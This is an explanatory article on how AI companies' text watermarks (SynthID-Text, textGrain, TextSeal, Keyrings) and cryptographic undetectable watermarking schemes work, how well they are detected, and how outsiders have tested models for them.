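Their scheme also needs much more computation if many answers have to be independent of one another. For *T* answers of *m* tokens each, the key must be much longer than *mT*² to make overlaps rare, and the detector's work grows in proportion to the key's length. For ten answers of 100 tokens, *mT*² is 10,000, and the version that can skip words took 3.2 seconds on a laptop to score a passage against a key of that length. For a million such answers, *mT*² would be 100 trillion, and a company with millions of users could not search a key that long. Kuditipudi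 and colleagues reply that the overlaps are hard to notice in practice and recommend a key of about 256 positions.

A seed window avoids the long search, but it must be long to prevent repeats. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that for ten answers from Alpaca-7B, the window would need about ten tokens, and that replacing more than roughly 10% of the words would then destroy the mark. They leave open whether any scheme can combine robustness, fast detection and freedom from repeats. Christ and colleagues use windows that grow until they contain enough entropy, which gives a stronger cryptographic guarantee but makes the mark fragile.

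Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested a second sampling rule, which needs only one random number per position. The software shuffles the vocabulary and lays the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. The model writes the word whose stretch contains the keyed number, so each word keeps its probability. The detector then checks whether high numbers go with words late in the shuffled order. This check is much faster, taking 0.004 seconds in its basic version with the 10,000-position key. But it needs two to three times as many tokens, so Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend it for jobs such as filtering machine-written text out of large training collections.

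### Shifts in probability that cancel out

A watermark can also favour certain words, as a green list does, while keeping each word's probability unchanged when averaged over keys. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, call such a mark unbiased and dispute the view that a stronger mark must mean worse text. Wu and colleagues extend this approach in their scheme, DiPmark.

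DiPmark uses the same line of shuffled words, with a new shuffle for each seed window. It moves the probability in the first fraction α of the line to the last fraction α, doubling the probability there. The software then makes an ordinary random draw from the new probabilities. With α = 0.5, the first half of the line disappears and the second half doubles. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) treats this case as identical to one of Hu and colleagues' rules.

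For every shuffle there is an equally likely one in the reverse order. Whatever a word loses in one it gains in the other, so the average stays the same. Here are the three weather words with α = 0.5:

| Next word | Unmarked | Order: grey, overcast, windy | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| overcast | 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| windy | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

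DiPmark's detector repeats the shuffle and counts the words from the later part of the order, much as it would count green words. It uses neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, both of which Hu and colleagues' detector needs, according to Wu and colleagues. It checked 1,000 texts from Meta's LLaMA-2 in 90 seconds.

The model still draws its words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers under one key. In the first order above, the model may write either "overcast" or "windy", but never "grey", its most likely word. A smaller α changes the word probabilities less. With α = 0.2, "grey" would keep a 30% chance in that order, but the mark would be weaker.

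Keeping the average fixed also limits the mark's strength, because an unbiased rule can only move the probability available to it. *BiMark* (2025) notes that a single shift may be hard to detect, so it applies several independent shifts in a row. Each shift preserves the average, and so does the whole series.

Like Aaronson's rule, DiPmark preserves the distribution of a whole answer only if no shuffle occurs twice in it, so Wu and colleagues keep a log of used windows. The log covers only one answer. If a company answers the same prompt many times with the same key, the same shuffles return, and their biases show up in the statistics instead of averaging out. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that unbiased marks can build up a bias over multiple generations in this way.

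## The schemes AI companies have built

By December 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral had published text watermarks designed for large-scale use. Each scheme can preserve every token's probability on average over keys. They differ mainly in how they keep answers varied after a company chooses its key, which is where Aaronson's rule is weakest.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues designed, picks each token in a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates from the next-token distribution. The same word can be drawn more than once, so likely words fill many of the places. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, called its g-value. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to another round with new g-values, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

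One round changes a word's probability from *p*(*x*) to

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*)(1 + *g*(*x*) − *G*)

where *G* is the total probability of all words with a g-value of 1. To see why, take a word with a 1. It can fill either place in a match, and it beats every opponent with a 0 and half of those with a 1. Its chance of winning is 2*p*(*x*)(1 − *G* + *G*/2), which equals *p*(*x*)(2 − *G*). A word with a 0 wins only half its matches against other 0s, so its chance is *p*(*x*)(1 − *G*).

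Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance. If "overcast" has a g-value of 1 and "grey" has 0, *G* is 0.5, so "overcast" rises to 75% and "grey" falls to 25%. If the g-values are swapped, "overcast" falls to 25%. If both words have the same g-value, nothing changes. These four cases are equally likely over all keys, so the chance of "overcast" still averages 50%. The same holds for any distribution, because *g*(*x*) and *G* both average one half and cancel out.

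A single round leaves a faint mark, so Dathathri and colleagues use 30 rounds, which they call layers. A real tournament with 30 rounds would need 2³⁰ candidates, or more than a billion, for every token. The software gets the same result by applying the formula 30 times and then drawing one token from the final probabilities. If the first layer has raised "overcast" to 75%, a second layer that favours it again raises it to 94%, and one that favours "grey" lowers it to 56%. The average of these two outcomes is still 75%. But after many layers, one word usually has most of the probability, so more layers give a stronger mark and less varied answers. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which accompanied a public version of the software, recommends 20 to 30 keys, one for each layer.

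The detector recomputes the g-values of the words in a passage and averages them. When the model chooses between two equally likely words, the chosen word has a g-value of 1 in the first layer 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. In the second layer the figure is 60.9%, because the first layer may already have made one word more likely than the other. Later layers add less and less evidence, so one version of the detector gives them less weight. A 200-token passage has 6,000 g-values over 30 layers, and in unmarked text their average is usually within 0.013 of 0.5.

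Google also offers a detector that learns from examples. Hugging Face recommends training it on at least 10,000 marked and unmarked texts, and says each watermarking configuration needs a new one. Meta's researchers chose the plain average for their comparisons in *TextSeal*, objecting that the trained detector offers no controlled false positive rate and that its results depend on the kind of text in its training data.

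SynthID-Text also has a distorting setting, in which more than two candidates compete in each match. This makes the mark easier to detect, but the shifts in a word's chances no longer cancel out. Suppose a word has a 10% chance and only one rival. With three candidates per match, the word wins 27.1% of the time when it has a 1 and its rival has a 0, and 0.1% of the time when the reverse is true. When the two tie, its chance stays at 10%, so its average over the four cases is 11.8%. Google used the non-distorting setting when it tried the mark on live Gemini traffic.

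Like DiPmark, SynthID-Text logs its seed windows and leaves repeats unmarked. The log can cover one answer or several, and a longer log gives a stronger guarantee against distortion but leaves more tokens unmarked. This loss of marked tokens matters most in code and in the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens and found that 16% of three-token windows repeated an earlier one when the model was answering general questions, and 34% when it was solving programming problems.

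The same general method is behind Claude's mark, though Google and Anthropic may well use different numbers of layers and different detectors.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The accompanying technical report has nine authors, including the statistician Weijie Su. Su had spent several years working out how best to detect Aaronson's watermark before he joined OpenAI, according to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

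SynthID-Text's number of layers controls the strength of the mark, but it does not directly tell a company how much variety the mark costs. textGrain measures this cost in entropy. If *P* is the model's next-token distribution and *Q* is the distribution that remains once the key is known, the scheme requires that

H(*P*) − average H(*Q*) ≤ β × H(*P*)

H is entropy, and the average is over keys. The number β (beta) is the entropy budget, the share of the model's randomness that the key may replace. At β = 0 the model samples as usual and the text carries no mark. Aaronson's rule replaces all of the randomness (β = 1), because the key and the preceding words determine the token.

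Xiang Li, the technical report's first author, gave a simple example to the journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In it, a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. A 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for an even choice, so this mark uses about 12% of the randomness. By the same measure, a single SynthID-Text layer uses about 9% of the randomness in an even choice.

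The budget is an average, as 机器之心 stresses. Under a particular key, some choices will lose more than the share β and others less.

To get the strongest mark within the budget, textGrain uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics first developed to find the cheapest way of moving goods from several places to several others. textGrain moves probability instead of goods. Solving this problem for the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the software first uses the key and the seed window to sort the words into random blocks. It then sets up a table with one row for each block and *m* columns. Each row must add up to the probability of its block, and each column must add up to 1/*m*. The key gives every cell a random number, which stands in for the cost of shipping. The software puts as much probability as possible in cells with low numbers, subject to the budget, which forces it to spread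 the rest around. It uses a standard method called Sinkhorn iteration, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until all the totals are right.

The key then picks one column, which sets how likely the model is to use each block. 机器之心 repeats an example from the technical report that starts with the text "The morning was". The blocks are {warm, calm}, {cold, sunny} and {mild, bright}, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In the column that the key picks, these become 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The model draws a block at random using these new probabilities, then draws a word within it using the words' original relative probabilities. The last column below is calculated from these numbers.

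| Next word | Block | Unmarked | Marked, in this column |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 1 | 30% | 3% |
| calm | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| cold | 2 | 25% | 49% |
| sunny | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| mild | 3 | 15% | 16% |
| bright | 3 | 10% | 11% |

"Cold" remains two and a half times as likely as "sunny". Averaged over all the columns, each block keeps its original probability, so the scheme is distortion-free for single tokens. The entropy of this choice falls by about a fifth, from 2.43 bits to 1.96. The model can still write any of the six words, and someone who asks again may get a different one.

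Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the detector. For each token in a passage, it rebuilds the blocks, finds the column set by the key and looks up the keyed number for the token's block. It converts that number into a value *Y* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the text is unmarked. Then it adds up −ln(1 − *Y*) over the passage, as Aaronson's detector does with its own keyed numbers.

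OpenAI tested the detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives the rates for different lengths, and 樊 gives those for text in which synonyms had replaced some of the words:

| Text | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
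| Mathematics | "substantially lower" |
| 400 tokens, before synonym replacement | 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% replaced by synonyms | 17% |

The text of OpenAI's announcement gives no percentage for mathematics. OpenAI attributes the drop to the smaller choice of words, which is consistent with the effect of entropy. OpenAI also wrote that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but according to Rijo the documents contain no figures for that comparison. The company said it would release the software as open source and add details to the technical report.

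Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's mark when the text is very predictable. In their analysis, as the text's length of *n* tokens grows, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks like *n*^(−*p*), and the chance that the model does not write its most likely token shrinks like *n*^(−*q*). Some test can reliably detect Aaronson's mark if 2*p* + *q* is less than 1. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, 2*p* + 2*q* must be less than 1. In unedited text *p* is zero, so if *q* is 2/3, Aaronson's mark is detectable and textGrain's is not. At 1,000 tokens, that value of *q* would correspond to a model that is about 99% sure of every token. The proof applies only as texts grow without limit, so it does not give a detection rate for any actual essay.

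Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee traced the loss to textGrain's limited number of columns. They constructed a toy scheme that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so leaving the model some randomness does not in itself cause the loss. The limited columns probably weaken detection because, under the sampling formula, a column can make a word at most *m* times as likely as before, so a rare word never provides very strong evidence. By contrast, under Aaronson's rule, a word with a probability of one in a million becomes certain when its keyed number is high enough. With a fixed number of columns, OpenAI's simple sum detects the mark wherever any test could, but its miss rate falls more slowly than the best possible as the text gets longer. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proposed a different test that uses the same scores and reaches the best rate.

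### TextSeal's two keys

Meta's TextSeal, from May 2026, keeps Aaronson's sampling rule but uses two secret keys. For each token, the software uses the second key with probability α and the first otherwise. With the default α of 0.1, if the first key leads to "overcast" and the second to "grey", the model writes "overcast" nine times in ten. Each key preserves the model's probabilities on average, so the mixture does too. The random choice of key makes no difference when both lead to the same word, as they usually do if the model is nearly certain.

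The second key also helps with repeated windows. The software can use one key the first time a window occurs and the other key the second time, so it falls back on an ordinary draw only the third time.

The text doesn't show which key produced each token, so the detector computes Aaronson's score under both keys and takes a weighted average, with weights 1 − α and α. It can then multiply each token's score by a second weight between 0.1 and 1, depending on the entropy at that point. This reduces the noise from forced words such as "Mathematica". To estimate the entropy, the detector runs a small language model over the passage. Without the entropy weights, a typical marked answer in Meta's test had a p-value of about 1 in 60,000. With weights from a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model, it was about 1 in 1.6 million, and with weights from the original 27-billion-parameter model, about 1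 in 160 million. The compressed model needed 1.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the original needed 50.

TextSeal's detector can also search for marked passages inside a longer document. It tests stretches of 50 tokens, 100, 200 and so on, and requires stronger evidence the more stretches it tests. Meta's team put a 400-token marked answer into unmarked Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document stopped working at around 4,000 tokens, but the search still found the answer in 12,000, with a p-value below 1 in 10,000. The search also worked when the team cut the answer into three pieces and scattered them through 8,000 tokens. It did much worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

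To check for false alarms, the team ran the detector on a million 256-token Wikipedia passages, and the false positive rate did not exceed the rate the team had calculated. The detector identified 63.3% of 6,000 answers by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

In October 2026, Sander and colleagues, largely the same team, published an improved version called TextSeal2. They had found that choosing randomly between keys wastes evidence. With α = 0.5, only one of the two scores for each token contains any signal. Averaging the scores therefore halves the signal, but it reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, because the two scores vary independently. This makes the signal-to-noise ratio √2 times worse than with one key. TextSeal2 instead merges the two keyed numbers for each candidate word. It converts both into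 values that follow a bell curve, adds them and divides by √2, which gives a value that follows the same bell curve. The detector can reproduce this merged value for every token.

To keep answers varied, TextSeal2 adds fresh random noise to the merged value, a technique Sander and colleagues took from *AutoMark*. A setting ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 controls how much of the final number comes from the keys. At ρ = 1 the token is fully determined, and at about 0.81 the keys use up roughly half the entropy. On 100-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, TextSeal2's detection rate was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's, depending on the model, and its answers were equally varied.

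### Watermarks and speculative decoding

Companies often speed up their models with speculative decoding, which interferes with a watermark. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, which is quicker than running the large model once for every token. The check ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

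Suppose the small model gives "grey" a 70% chance and "overcast" 30%, while the large model gives each 50%. In the basic version of the check, the software always keeps a drafted "overcast". It keeps a drafted "grey" with probability 50/70, or about 71%, and otherwise replaces it with "overcast". "Grey" then appears in 70% × 50/70 = 50% of cases, which matches the large model. After a replacement, the software throws away the rest of the draft and starts another round.

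The replacement token is difficult to watermark because the software has to draw it from the probability the draft left uncovered. Running the same keyed contest again with these new probabilities would distort the text, since the replacement has already lost the first contest. TextSeal marks the draft with its first key and the replacement with its second. This does not reduce speed, but it splits the evidence between two keys. OpenAI's method for textGrain compares the marked distributions of the two models instead of the original ones. The tokens keep a single mark, but the large model accepts fewer of the draft's tokens, and in Sander and colleagues' test each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

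TextSeal2 avoids both drawbacks by using the race from Aaronson's scheme, in which each word has a random finishing time. When the drafted word wins, every other word still has some time left to run. Because the finishing times follow an exponential distribution, the time a word has left does not depend on how long it has already run, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on its age. The remaining times are therefore as random as the original ones, and the software can use them for a second race that determines where the draft should stop and which word should follow. The winner still depends on the same keyed numbers, and the detector needs no changes.

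Sander and colleagues compared the schemes using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with a 0.8-billion-parameter model drafting eight tokens per round. The questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. They measured variety by Self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that answers to the same question share, and compared detection at equal Self-BLEU. These are the detection rates for 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

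| Scheme | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, OpenAI's method | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding affects detection more than the choice of scheme does. Each round produced 2.74 tokens on average, so the last token of each round, usually a replacement, made up 37% of the text. Detection fell sharply when the baselines drew that token with a separate key. A company that quotes a detection rate for text generated without speculative decoding may therefore overstate how detectable the watermark is in its users' text.

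The results for ordinary generation also conflict with the earlier paper. In *TextSeal*, Meta's scheme beat SynthID-Text at every level of variety, but SynthID-Text did better in this test. The May test used a larger model, longer answers and entropy weights, while this one used the plain scores. Since OpenAI had not released its code, Sander and colleagues wrote their own version of textGrain, whose settings may differ from those in ChatGPT.

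These differences in speed matter less than they might seem to, because choosing a token takes much less time than running the model. According to *TextSeal*, large models take 20 to 60 milliseconds per token, to which the two-key draw adds about 0.07 milliseconds and SynthID-Text's layers about 0.24. Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds for their version of textGrain's optimal transport, and 0.2 to 0.4 for a simplified one.

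### Mistral's Keyrings and TextOrca

The French company Mistral published its watermark, Keyrings, on 2 December 2026, together with a detector called TextOrca. *Keyrings and TextOrca* again starts from Aaronson's rule. The company holds *L* keyrings with *m* keys each, and the software picks one keyring at random for each request, whereas TextSeal makes a random choice at each token. Two requests with the same prompt can therefore get quite different answers. With 64 keyrings, the chance that both use the same one is 1 in 64.

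A detector that tried all 64 keyrings would have 64 chances of a false match. To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1%, a simple correction would require a p-value below about 1 in 64,000 from any single keyring. Adding keyrings therefore increases variety but makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. Mistral tested 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings, mostly with eight keys in each. The software can also mix in random noise as TextSeal2 does, with ρ = 0.95 in Mistral's main version.

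TextOrca, like TextSeal's detector, gives some tokens more weight than others, and it sets the weights by sorting tokens into bands of probability. The two detectors calculate p-values differently. In unmarked text, the total is a weighted sum of exponential random numbers. Meta's team found the exact formula for such a sum numerically unstable, so TextSeal approximates the sum's distribution with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. Mistral uses an exact expression for the tail that is conservative, so the real false positive rate should be no higher than the stated one. Mistral's method can set the threshold without a trial run on unmarked text. The proofs of its guarantees have been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

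Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% for 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using a model it calls ML4. It compared schemes at an equal loss of variety, 3.3 points of Self-BLEU, and found Keyrings ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Keyrings also led on two Qwen models. Some of the lead comes from the detector, TextOrca, which also found the mark in more of TextSeal's outputs than Meta's entropy-weighted detector did. Keyrings also works with speculative decoding, and Mistral ran the comparison with and without it.

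### How the four compare

OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each found their own scheme at least roughly level with the competition, in tests they designed themselves. Their headline percentages don't show which scheme is best, because test conditions vary. OpenAI reports a detection rate of about 80% for textGrain at 200 tokens with a false positive rate of 1%, while Meta's copy of textGrain reached 89% at the same length with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The scheme was the same, but the two companies used different models, different questions and probably different budgets, any of which can matter more than the sampling rule. Sander and colleagues' figures for SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal are comparable because they come from one experiment, but Keyrings appeared too late to be included.

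| | SynthID-Text | textGrain | TextSeal | Keyrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of single tokens, averaged over keys | None with two candidates per match, some with more | None | None | None |
| Source of variety | Random draw after the layers; fewer layers leave more freedom | Random draw within an entropy budget | Random choice between two keys at each token | Random keyring for each request, with optional noise |
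| Detector | Average of g-values, or a trained classifier | Sum of keyed scores | Average of scores under both keys, with optional entropy weights | TextOrca: weighted sum with a cautious p-value |
| Developer's own detection rates | Not comparable: older models and a 1% false positive rate | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, at a 1% false positive rate | 63.3% on answers in five languages, at 0.1% | 91–95% at 256 tokens, at 0.1% |
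| Meta's test: 200 tokens, 0.1% false positive rate | 89% | 89% (Meta's copy) | 81% | Not tested |
| The same with speculative decoding | 50% | 67%, or 84% with OpenAI's method | 71% | Not tested |

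## Whether someone without the key can find or fake the mark

All four companies reuse their keys across answers, so their marks leave statistical traces that an outsider could look for by collecting many answers. Cryptographers have designed marks that provably leave no such traces, but none of the four companies uses them, mainly because they break easily or need text in which the model had a lot of choice.

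### A game between a tester and a model

In the game that Christ and colleagues use to define undetectability, a tester without the key queries a model and has to work out whether it is the marked one. The scheme is undetectable if every efficient tester *D* satisfies

|Pr[*D* outputs "marked" for the unmarked model] − Pr[*D* outputs "marked" for the marked model]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the length of the key, negl(λ) is a negligible amount, and the second probability is an average over random keys. The tester can also look up all the original model's next-token probabilities, which companies rarely reveal, so it has more information than a real user.

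A company could win this game by not marking anything, so Christ and colleagues also require the detector to almost always find the mark in an answer with enough entropy, while keeping a negligible false positive rate. They measure the entropy of the answer actually given, as −log₂ of its probability, rather than the average over all possible answers. A model that gives a stock refusal half the time and a long story the other half has a high average entropy, but the refusal can't carry a mark.

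A tester without the key can sometimes detect a distortion-free watermark. Suppose the key is a fixed list of random numbers, and the tester asks the model for 20 coin tosses. Averaged over keys, all sequences are equally likely, but a tester who repeats the request gets the same 20 tosses again. With the unmarked model, that would happen about once in a million tries.

Even if the company keeps many lists and picks one at random for each answer, a tester can still find the mark, as Christ and Gunn (2024) explain in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. The detector has to try every list, so the company can't have more lists than it can search, and a tester with similar resources can collect enough answers to see the repeats. They also concede that a watermark may not need to be undetectable, since some noticeable changes could be harmless. They want undetectability anyway because nobody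 can measure the quality of a model's text in every possible use.

### A seed hidden in the answer itself

To win the game, a company needs fresh random numbers for every answer, and its detector has to be able to recover them later. Christ and colleagues compute them from the key and the opening of the answer itself. If the company instead used the key and a serial number for each answer, the detector would have to try every serial number ever used.

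Their scheme works with bits, so the software first gives every token a code of zeros and ones. GPT-4's 100,277 tokens need 17 bits each. Suppose the model has only four words to choose from: "grey" (code 00, probability 40%), "overcast" (01, 30%), "windy" (10, 20%) and "wet" (11, 10%). The first bit has a 70% chance of being 0. If it is 0, the second bit has a 40/70 chance of being 0, or about 57%. Multiplying the two chances gives 40%, so writing bit by bit doesn't change how often the model uses "grey".

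The model begins its answer with ordinary random draws. After each bit, the software adds −log₂ *p* to a running total, where *p* is the probability of the bit it drew. Once the total reaches λ, everything written so far becomes the seed *r*. From then on, the software writes a 1 at position *i* if

*F*(*k*, *r*, *i*) ≤ *p*ᵢ

and a 0 otherwise. *F* is a pseudorandom function with outputs between 0 and 1, *k* is the key and *p*ᵢ is the model's probability that this bit is 1. This works like Wang's simulated coin, so each bit keeps its probability. An answer that never accumulates λ bits of entropy gets no mark.

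The text doesn't show where the seed ends, so the detector tries every possible opening as the seed. For each one, it recomputes the function's output *u* at every later position and adds ln(1/*u*) to a score if the text has a 1 there, or ln(1/(1 − *u*)) if it has a 0. On average, a bit of unmarked text adds 1 and a bit of marked text adds 1 + 0.69*H*, where *H* is the bit's entropy. If the *n* bits after some opening score more than *n* + λ√*n*, the detector reports a mark.

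The proof of undetectability relies on the seed having at least λ bits of entropy. Two answers therefore almost never share a seed, so the function almost never receives the same input twice. A tester could then tell marked text from unmarked text only by breaking the function. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The guarantees against detection and false alarms hold for any model and any text. The detector finds the mark in an answer of *L* bits once the answer's entropy reaches roughly λ√*L*, up to a constant factor.

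The mark is undetectable but also fragile because a pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs for two inputs that differ in a single bit. If an editor changes one word in the seed stretch, the detector computes the wrong numbers for the rest of the answer and finds no mark. Inserting a word later also does damage, because it shifts every bit that follows. Christ and colleagues have a version that starts a new seed whenever enough new entropy has accumulated, which lets the detector work on excerpts and limits the harm from one edit. Even so, large blocks of text have to stay completely unchanged, according to Mazor, Morgan and Pass (*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, FORC 2026).

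### Codes that look like noise

Christ and Gunn's repair uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have changed. Ordinary codes have a visible structure, but theirs is a pseudorandom code, whose structure can be seen only with the key. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the codewords from fresh random bits, however many it collects.

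The software draws a new codeword for each answer and uses its bits in place of random ones. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the software copies the codeword's bit. If the model gives 1 a probability of 70%, the software writes a 1 whenever the codeword has a 1, but when the codeword has a 0, it writes a 0 only 60% of the time. Half of the codeword's bits are 0, so the text gets a 0 in 30% of cases, which matches the model's probability, and the text agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. The answer is therefore a copy of the codeword with some bits wrong, and editing the text adds more errors.

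Detection doesn't require knowing which codeword the software used, because all codewords share the same hidden structure. In Christ and Gunn's basic construction, that structure is a secret collection of small groups of positions. Most groups in a codeword contain an even number of 1s, while in random bits only half do. Suppose each group has three positions and starts out even. If 10% of the bits then flip at random, about 76% of the groups are still even, and if 20% flip, about 61% are. With enough groups, even 61% is easy to tell from 50%. A changed bit affects only the groups that contain it, whereas in the earlier scheme one changed bit in the seed destroyed the whole mark.

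Christ and Gunn need a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions, mainly that learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone has to recover a secret string of bits after being told whether the sums of many selections of those bits are odd or even, with some of the answers wrong. Under this assumption, they prove that the mark is undetectable and that, in a long enough text, it survives cropping, random substitution of any constant share of the bits below 50%, and random deletion of any constant share below 100%. The result for deletions also assumes that the mismatches between text and codeword look random.

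A person editing an essay changes words rather than random bits, and replacing one word can change up to 17 bits at once. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) presents a code that handles edits of any kind, including insertions, even if an adversary chooses where to make them. The code needs a large vocabulary and high entropy in many of the tokens. Mazor and colleagues show that some loss of robustness is unavoidable when entropy is low. If every token is one of two equally likely words, an editor allowed to change half of the tokens can turn the text into at least half of all possible sequences. The detector must then either miss at least one of those sequences or flag random text at least half the time.

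Below that limit, Mazor and colleagues improve on earlier work. Their scheme needs only one bit of entropy in a constant share of the tokens, however large the vocabulary, and the mark survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens. Their definition of random replacement is also closer to real editing, since it covers an editor who chooses a set of synonyms for each word in advance and applies them at random places. Under a newer and less tested assumption, the scheme tolerates arbitrary edits to a very small share of the tokens. That share shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy, so halving the number of such tokens in a text cuts the tolerated edits to about a sixteenth.

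| Scheme | Entropy needed | Edits tolerated | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Can be well below one bit per token | None within a large block | One-way functions |
| Christ and Gunn | Grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size | Random substitutions; random deletions under an extra assumption | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Golowich and Moitra | Similar, and the vocabulary must be large | Arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions | A special kind of pseudorandom function |
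| Mazor and colleagues | One bit in a constant share of tokens | Random substitutions; random deletions under an extra assumption | Learning parity with noise is hard |

These proofs apply to sufficiently long texts, so a company can't use them to predict how a 300-word answer would fare. Researchers have also used pseudorandom codes to mark images.

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, offer a much simpler scheme that they also call undetectable. At each step, the software randomly gives one colour to half the vocabulary and another to the rest. It pairs the most likely word of one colour with the most likely word of the other, and so on down the ranking. A secret coin toss decides which colour to favour. In each pair, the favoured word's probability rises by the smaller of the two probabilities, and the other word's falls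 by the same amount. If "grey" (40%) is paired with "overcast" (30%), "grey" gets either 70% or 10%, which averages 40%. The detector checks whether too many of the text's words have the colour favoured at their step. For 200 tokens and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the threshold is about 63%.

The scheme needs no cryptographic assumption, but its key must be as long as the text, and inserting or deleting a single word misaligns the text with the key. Abdalla and Vershynin note that their guarantee, unlike that of Christ and colleagues, covers only text written with a key that nobody has used before. They expect some loss of quality if a company reuses the key. The scheme therefore does not replace pseudorandom codes.

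### What outsiders have found by querying models

Practical schemes have no such proofs, and outsiders have tried to detect their marks. In 2023, Tang and colleagues published tests that needed either the same model without its mark or the model's raw scores, neither of which a company normally provides. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that need only prompts and answers, with a separate test for each of three families of watermark.

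With a green list, the favoured words depend only on the last few tokens. In one test, researchers asked models to complete sentences that began with words like "I bought", followed by a repeated digit, using a random fruit from a list of four. An unmarked model may choose one fruit more often than the others, but the digit should hardly affect its choice. If a certain digit makes the model choose a fruit more or less often whatever the opening words, a green list is the likely reason.

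Someone without the key can detect schemes with a long secret sequence, such as the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues, because the marked model repeats whole outputs. The team asked for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An unmarked model should write 1,000 distinct continuations. By their formula, a model whose key has 256 positions would write only about 251, and one whose key has 2,048 positions about 791.

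The third test is for schemes such as DiPmark that log their seed windows and leave repeats unmarked. This lets an outsider compare the model's answers with and without the mark. If the model chooses between two fruits differently after a new window than after a used one, it probably has a watermark.

Across seven open models, the median result of each test was significant only when the model carried a mark of the matching family. The tests for the two distortion-free families cost an estimated 30 and 10 cents per run, compared with $3 for the green-list test. The green-list test also detected SynthID-Text when Gloaguen and colleagues marked open models with it. They then tried all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark, so those models either had none at the time or had one that the tests couldn't detect. A variant of Aaronson's scheme that used ideas from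 Christ and colleagues was harder to detect, but its mark was also weaker.

Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's documentation listed as watermarked in September 2026, but the green-list test found nothing in any of ten configurations. Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. If SynthID-Text's log of used windows includes the prompt, the digits that the tester typed count as a repeat, so the mark is off where the test measures it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way.

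A new version of the test gave the model a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so that the model had to produce new tokens. The nine numbers differed only in their last digit. With Fable, the share of answers naming the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points between the numbers. It varied by 7 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 points with Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic listed as marked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some numbers more often than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

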